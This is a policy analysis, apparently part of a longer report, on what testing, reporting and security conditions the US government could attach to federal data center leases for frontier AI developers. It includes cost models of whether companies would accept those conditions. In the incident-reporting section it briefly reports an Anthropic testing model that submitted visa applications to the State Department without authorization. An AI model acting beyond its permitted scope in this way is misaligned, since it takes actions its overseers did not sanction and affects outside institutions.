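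### Choosing a trigger

The duty to test doesn't have to depend on the site at all. The table applies four possible triggers to the same model.

| Trigger | Models covered | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Those trained or run at the leased site | Covers the March version, and perhaps nothing later | The company can move sensitive work elsewhere |
| Company | Every frontier model the developer makes while it uses the site | Covers all versions | The company has to accept much more |
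| Capability | Those that pass a set level of dangerous ability | Covers the June version | Someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing |
| Training compute | Those that took more than a set number of operations | At 10^26, covers the model from May | Efficient models can be strong and stay below the line |

Compute, the total number of operations used in training, is attractive because a company can estimate it before training starts and a landlord can roughly check it. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second, they need around a month to reach 10^26 operations. If a company ran a cluster of that size for three months and reported far less, the landlord would have reason to question the report. In the example, however, the leased site accounts for only 8 × 10^25 operations. The model passes 10^26 at the private site, where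 the landlord can't measure compute.

The number of operations used in training is also a poor guide to what a model can do. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A lease with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, so an outsider might well have assumed that the threshold covered them.

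Any fixed compute threshold will eventually miss models as capable as those it once covered, because training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. An agency could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more harmless models. That matters less in a lease with one tenant than in a law for a whole industry.

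Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), defined frontier training as developing a model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time, in either performance or compute. Because the definition doesn't use a fixed number, it doesn't go out of date, and it would cover a model that reaches state-of-the-art performance with less compute. But "approximately" is open to dispute, and a company would need to know how its rivals' unreleased models perform to be sure whether its own model qualified.

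A trigger based on a model's capabilities most closely matches what the government cares about. The table notes the circularity of having to test a model to learn whether it needs government testing. This is manageable if the company first runs a short standard screen and calls in the government's testers only when a model scores above a set level. The NSA's benchmark for covered models could be part of that screen, except that it is classified and covers only hacking.

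The most workable design is probably a company-wide duty with a capability screen at fixed points, such as the end of training and the start of wide internal use. As a backstop, the company would also have to give notice of any run that uses a very large amount of compute. The developer would have to sign along with the tenant, and the contract would have to cover the developer's subsidiaries. These terms are far more demanding than a rule about one building, but such a rule would miss the model in the example.

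### What a tenant could report

Reports are cheaper than tests, and companies already make some of them.

| Report | What it could contain | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Thefts of weights, break-ins, and models that act outside their limits | State law for some serious cases; a White House demand with no stated penalty |
| Security audits | The results, with deadlines for fixing failures | The accord calls for outside audits, but it is voluntary |
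| Large training runs | Start date, number of chips, expected compute and purpose | Apparently no general federal duty since President Trump repealed the October 2023 order on AI |
| Investors | New owners, lenders and directors | Site terms such as those at Oak Ridge |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known state law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death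 or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California already asks developers about internal models, which may never reach the federal testing program. But SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt. Kaplan's figures show another gap, because the law doesn't count a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model." A lease could close both gaps by requiring the developer to report any suspected theft of weights, regardless of how much compute the model took or whether anyone has been harmed.

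In October 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that White House officials had told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, calling this "not optional". The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, but a lease could include both.

In the case behind the demand, one of Anthropic's testing models submitted visa applications to the State Department through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any of the department's systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on October 8, as Curi and colleagues describe. If a rule had required a report within three days of discovery, the department would have heard about a week sooner, but four months would still have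 passed between the first application and the discovery. To shorten that gap, the contract would have to require the company to keep records of what its models do and to review them.

If every incident put the lease at risk, a company would have a reason not to look for incidents. It would be better to penalize companies for reporting late or concealing incidents, but not for incidents they report honestly.

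Notice of large training runs would let testers plan their work before a model exists. The October 2023 order required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the weights. This information would also be valuable to a competitor or a spy, so an agency should ask only for what its testers will use.

### Can a company trust the tester?

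Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Any tester with deep access could leak a method or take a bribe, and the government has failed to guard its own secrets before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, but in a voluntary framework that the public cannot read. A contract could set them out in full. Requiring testers to work on the company's machines would help more than any promise, because the government would not have a copy that could be stolen or leaked.

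The government would be testing models that it also buys, since the Defense Department is a customer of leading developers. The NSA both defends networks and breaks into them, so if its testers found that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, some of their colleagues would want to use it. Military buyers might also prefer that testers overlook a flaw in a model the military already depends on. Biden's order covered both testing and purchasing, with one term on evaluations and another on selling the government access. A lease should bar officials from applying test findings to procurement or operations, though a company could rarely prove a violation.

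The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that government agencies make the final decision. These centers do not depend on money from AI companies, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. But the Defense Department, the government's largest buyer of AI for war, would choose the centers and already holds contracts with them, so they would be less independent of the department than of the developers.

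A civilian agency would be further from that conflict. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI was supposed to be such an agency, but it now publishes nothing and appears to be moving toward the White House.

Officials could also use a lease to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. In early 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials would have much more leverage than that label gave them if they could stop a multibillion-dollar cluster by declaring a test failed. At Oak Ridge, a tenant could not appeal the Energy Department's decisions about foreign influence.

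Careful drafting can reduce this danger. The contract could list the tests in advance, set a deadline for results, and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes within weeks. It could also make refusing a test a breach. A bad result would not by itself end the lease, but the company would have to restrict the model at the site until it had fixed the problem. Such terms protect a company willing to fight the government in court, but they help less if it has many other permits and contracts that depend on the same administration's goodwill.

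### Who would do the work?

The government may not have enough people to do the testing a contract would require. If CAISI completed its more than 40 evaluations over about two years and spent its entire budget on them, it spent at most half a million dollars on each. Studying a frontier model's weights on the company's premises, several times during development, would cost much more. If the contract barred a company from using its model until the tests were done, a shortage of testers would delay the company.

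The tenant could pay for the testing. CAISI's annual budget equals 0.01% of the $100 billion that the Paducah complex is expected to cost. However, company payments to a federal agency normally go to the Treasury unless Congress lets the agency keep them. The tenant could instead pay an outside evaluator chosen by the agency, much as in the sample security clause. Signatories of the White House accord have already agreed to outside assessment in principle, so the main changes would be who picks the assessor and who sees the results.

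The government would need its own staff, rather than a private firm, to run some tests, because knowing what to look for in a nuclear or biological weapons test can require classified information. An agency could protect the tenant from delays by writing in a time limit, so that the company could proceed if the testers had not started within 30 days. But if the government had too few testers to start in time, it would lose its chance to test.

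## When would a company accept the conditions?

A company that can refuse a federal offer will accept the conditions only if the time it gains is worth more than the cost of meeting them. Five numbers are enough to estimate roughly how much a company would pay.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The value to the company of one month of operation |
| m | The months that federal help saves if it works |
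| p | The chance that it works |
| d | The months that the security work adds |
| o | The cost of the other conditions, such as clean power or testing |

On average, the help saves pm months. Subtracting d gives the net gain in months, and multiplying by v turns that into money. The most the company would pay for security is therefore:

v(pm − d) − o

The months saved depend on what the company would otherwise do, so it should compare the federal offer with its best alternative rather than an average project. Only work that postpones the opening counts toward d, so vetting staff during construction costs money but doesn't add to the delay.

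### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion and the company spreads that over 60 months. That is about $0.67 billion a month, a crude estimate of v. Federal help would save 12 months but has only a 50% chance of working, the security work adds three months, and there are no other conditions. The company gains three months on average, so it would pay up to $2 billion for security, or 5% of the capital.

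A gigawatt now costs more than that. Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, put the price at up to $47 billion for a site using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That raises v to about $0.78 billion and the limit to $2.35 billion. The limit is still 5% of the capital, because a more expensive data center also loses more when it is idle.

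The answer is much more sensitive to p and d. The table keeps m at 12 months and o at zero.

| | d = 1 month | d = 3 months | d = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 25% | $1.6 billion | $0 | −$2.4 billion |
| p = 50% | $3.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| p = 75% | $6.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

A negative number means the company would refuse even if the security equipment were free. The company breaks even when p equals d divided by m, so accepting a three-month security delay requires at least a one-in-four chance of saving a year. There is no public evidence yet that federal help has opened an AI data center sooner, so a cautious company might well assume a lower chance.

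The $2.35 billion also has to cover any output lost because security slows work after the site opens. If the rules reduce the data center's useful output by 5% for five years, the company loses the equivalent of three months of operation, which uses up the whole amount and leaves nothing for security itself. This could easily happen at the highest security levels, where the costs are still unknown. But the company would have bought some security anyway, and only the extra counts against the limit.

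The company would accept costlier security requirements if they took effect only after the government had delivered the promised help. Once it knew it would save 12 months, it would pay up to v(m − d), or about $7 billion. But builders have to design some protections into a data center from the start, so some of the security work can't wait for that help.

### How much is a month worth?

Dividing the capital by 60 assumes that all of it sits idle during a delay. Chips make up most of the cost, and they usually arrive at the end of construction. A company that learns of a delay early enough may be able to order them later and lose much less.

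Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated the cost of delay differently, by modeling the revenue, costs and taxes of a 100-megawatt data center over 12 years, plus its remaining value at the end. In their model, a three-month delay cost $178 million and a one-year delay $543 million. Multiplying by ten for a gigawatt gives a cost of $0.45 billion to $0.6 billion per month of delay. The limit in the example would then be $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, which is lower than the first estimate, but not drastically.

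A month's revenue would be too high a value for v. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put monthly revenue at nearly $200 million for their data center, or about $2 billion for a gigawatt. A delay only postpones most of this revenue, so three months of delay cost less in their model than one month's revenue.

A developer of frontier models might still value a month more highly than a landlord would, because it can use the computers to build a better model, which brings in customers and helps with the next model. These gains are hard to estimate and depend on AI remaining profitable. The Carnegie model assumes that an hour on one Nvidia GB200 chip sells for $10.

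### Why speed matters more than cheap power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. IFP calculated in 2025 that an H100 chip used about $552 of electricity a year, compared with $11,250 of yearly capital cost. Estimates for newer chips show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI put the total cost of a one-gigawatt site with GB200 systems at $8.5 billion a year. Its assumptions about prices and use imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Liu's estimate for Vera Rubin was $1.3 billion a year for electricity and six times that for hardware depreciation. Much of the difference between the two electricity bills probably comes from the price of power. Epoch AI used about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein used 15 cents and also estimated $1.3 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity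 actually cost*.

Even on Liu's figures, halving the price of power for a year would save $0.65 billion, less than the site loses in one idle month. Cheap electricity is therefore a weak incentive for security. The table compares it with other changes in the Carnegie model, with its figures again multiplied by ten to represent a gigawatt.

| Change | Loss over the life of a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|
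| One-year delay | $5.4 billion |
| Electricity price doubles | $4.4 billion |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $3.4 billion |
| Three-month delay | $1.8 billion |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $1.7 billion |
| Price of on-site gas turbines doubles | $1.7 billion |
| Equipment costs no longer deductible upfront | $0.6 billion |

These figures also help to estimate o, the cost of the other conditions. A clean-power rule that raised electricity costs by 25% would cost about $1.1 billion, nearly half the limit in the example. The AI Now Institute's proposal would in effect require a tenant to give up typical state tax breaks, which alone would cost more than the company was willing to pay for security. A government that wants strong security therefore has to be sparing with its other demands.

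### Private land, gas turbines and state incentives

Some companies can already build quickly without federal land. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The first phase was running 13 to 16 months after work began, depending on the estimate. In Indiana, Amazon brought nearly 500 megawatts online for Anthropic within 18 months. A federal site would have to be even faster to save either company time.

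On-site gas power is a large part of the reason. A data center that uses it can open a year or more sooner than one that waits for the grid, and about 30% of planned American data centers expect to generate power on site. Gas turbines are scarce, but GE Vernova now says it has sold out through 2028, a shorter backlog than IFP reported. The company is also raising its prices, according to The Information, but this is unlikely to deter many buyers, since paying double for turbines costs slightly less than waiting three months.

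Gas is a better alternative for a site of a few hundred megawatts than for one of several gigawatts, because very large on-site plants are harder to keep reliable and few contractors have experience with them. Federal help should therefore be most valuable to a company planning a multi-gigawatt campus, provided the help includes power. Land alone doesn't solve the problem, since even the Portsmouth project will rely mostly on gas and needs turbines as other gas-powered projects do.

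State governments also compete with the federal offer. Their typical tax incentives are worth more than the $2.35 billion limit, and some states issue permits quickly. A state gains jobs and tax revenue from a data center, while the whole country bears the harm if someone steals a model, so the state has little reason to add a demanding security condition.

But private sites are becoming harder to get. In a Gallup survey that Fortune (2026) cited, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and that the research firm Sightline had counted more than ten new state moratorium proposals in a month. Christian's *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (2026) cited *Financial Times* figures showing that 47 large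 projects had fallen through that year by October. Bernstein's analysts thought only about 35% of planned sites were feasible.

The biggest companies seem to have avoided most of this trouble. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data center construction, disputes claims of mass delays. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for space in other companies' data centers changed by less than 5%. Both accounts can be right if most of the failed projects belonged to weaker developers. Uptime Intelligence's *AI facility developers advised to take a methodical approach* (2026) also found that developers frequently struggle to deliver the capacity they promise.

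Local opposition strengthens the government's bargaining position more with some companies than with others. A developer that has just lost a zoning fight may be eager for federal land, while a large cloud company with several sites under construction can wait for a better offer.

### Sites abroad

Building abroad would save a company little time, even in the Gulf states, which have a reputation for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Both figures assume favorable local rules, and the American one is more accurate for Texas than for California. The averages were 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany.

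These estimates do not account for the war in Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The Carnegie team calculated that a long war would make an Emirati data center worth about 8% less than an American one. That makes the Gulf a weaker alternative than it was when IFP warned about it in 2025.

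Other countries are making their own offers. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators. For an eligible 100-megawatt site, the tax savings could exceed half a billion dollars, about as much as the company would gain by opening a year sooner. But construction there can be slow. Colt, an American company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start operating a 100-megawatt site. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity and faster planning decisions, and the government hopes to connect sites to the grid up to five years sooner.

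A company needs only one good site abroad, so any of these countries could weaken the American offer without being better than the United States on average.

### Has the fall in AI shares reduced demand for sites?

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and Nvidia fell 9.3% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). If investors are right that AI will earn less than they had hoped, a month of data center operation is worth less, and companies should be willing to give up less in exchange for federal help.

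The richest companies show little sign so far of needing fewer sites. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A company facing such delays wants sites sooner. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies, including four Chinese ones, would increase their spending by 60% in 2027. These figures all predate the November fall, so companies may have changed their plans since.

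Companies that rely on borrowing, however, owe interest even before their data centers open. Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) linked a fall in AI stocks to worries that expensive loans would slow construction. CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to AI companies, had about $50 billion of debt and a bond yielding around 15% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). At that rate, every $10 billion borrowed costs $125 million a month in interest.

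The fall therefore seems to have made finance scarcer without making sites easier to find. A developer might now accept strict conditions in return for a federal loan, but it is also more likely to run out of money before it finishes. Even projects on federal land depend on nervous investors. *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026), a financial blog post, reports that SB Energy, the developer at Portsmouth, was one of three companies that paused or withdrew plans to list their shares in October.

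### Who would accept an optional deal?

The same offer can be well worth accepting for one company and worthless to another, because their alternatives differ so much. In the table, three imaginary companies each plan a one-gigawatt site. For all three, the help has a 50% chance of working, security adds three months, and v is $0.78 billion.

| Company | Best alternative | Months saved if help works | Most it would pay for security |
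|---|---|---|---|
| A | A private site with turbines on order | 2 | Less than nothing; it declines |
| B | A private site waiting for the grid | 12 | $2.4 billion |
| C | No site that is large enough | 24 | $7 billion |

If the security costs $2 billion, companies B and C accept and A declines, which economists call self-selection. Company A keeps its ordinary security, so its researchers can work faster than those at B and C. B and C gain time once, at the start, but the security rules slow them down every month. After a few years they could be behind again and have a strong reason to ask for weaker rules.

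If B and C accept the security conditions but A does not, the country gets less protection than one might expect from securing two companies out of three. If all three have similar models, a foreign intelligence service can steal A's. The expensive security at B and C would then protect their own models but would not keep the technology from that service.

Some of the most important companies could decline. Google trains frontier models and spends heavily on its own data centers, so it may have little need for a federal site. OpenAI and Anthropic might be more interested. They have pushed so hard for new data centers that they accepted unusually high costs and were less careful about due diligence, according to the *Financial Times* report that Christian summarized.

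Companies that already have good security would also be keen to accept, because the conditions would hardly delay them. With no delay (d = 0), the limit rises from $2.35 billion to $4.7 billion. The government would then give its most attractive benefit to the companies whose behavior it changes least. It could avoid some of this waste by requiring more than the leading companies already do, but that would drive away more of the companies with weaker security.

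### One condition for every large project

The government could instead require the same security of every data center that trains or stores a frontier model, whether or not it receives federal help. Company A would then have to comply too, and no American developer would fall behind another by protecting its models. The government also wouldn't have to find a benefit large enough to persuade each company.

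The companies would still bear the cost. By the first method above, a three-month delay costs $2.35 billion per gigawatt. If it affected all 50 gigawatts that Anthropic expected American AI to need by 2028, the total would be nearly $120 billion, before any spending on security itself. This is probably too high, because part of the value of an extra month is a lead over rivals, which companies don't lose if they all wait. The cost is still a good reason to exempt data centers that hold no frontier models.

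A common condition could also push projects abroad. In the Carnegie rankings, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a data center, but an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. A delay of three months would do less damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest giving allies preferential access to advanced chips, partly in return for common standards on matters such as data center security. That would make it harder for companies to avoid the condition by moving.

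The ratepayer protection pledge is a recent precedent for asking nearly every major company to accept conditions at once. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI all promised to pay for their own power and grid upgrades. Data Center Frontier called the result a "green light with conditions." Because most of the main competitors signed, none of them gave up much advantage over the others.

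However, the pledge asked companies for a fairly small payment. At Portsmouth, the developer's $4.2 billion of transmission work comes to about $0.4 billion per gigawatt, or roughly half a month's operation by the first method. The companies' willingness to pay that does not show that they would accept months of delay. The pledge is also voluntary, and Data Center Frontier did not list Anthropic among the signatories.

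The government could instead make the upfront tax deduction for equipment depend on security, as Senator Warner's bill would make it depend on a green-building rating. But losing that deduction costs a one-gigawatt site only about $0.6 billion over its life, according to the Carnegie estimates. If meeting the security condition would delay the site by three months, the company would do better to give up the deduction.

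The government also can't make the deal universal by offering everyone priority for turbines or a grid connection, because m would then fall toward zero. Priority can reward a few projects, while measures such as shorter reviews or new power lines can help many at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support fast-track reviews for projects that meet set criteria. Their examples concern energy, grid costs and local economic benefits, but a government could add security.

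A binding rule for every large project would probably need an act of Congress. In writing it, Congress could draw on what agencies had learned from offering an optional deal at two or three federal sites.
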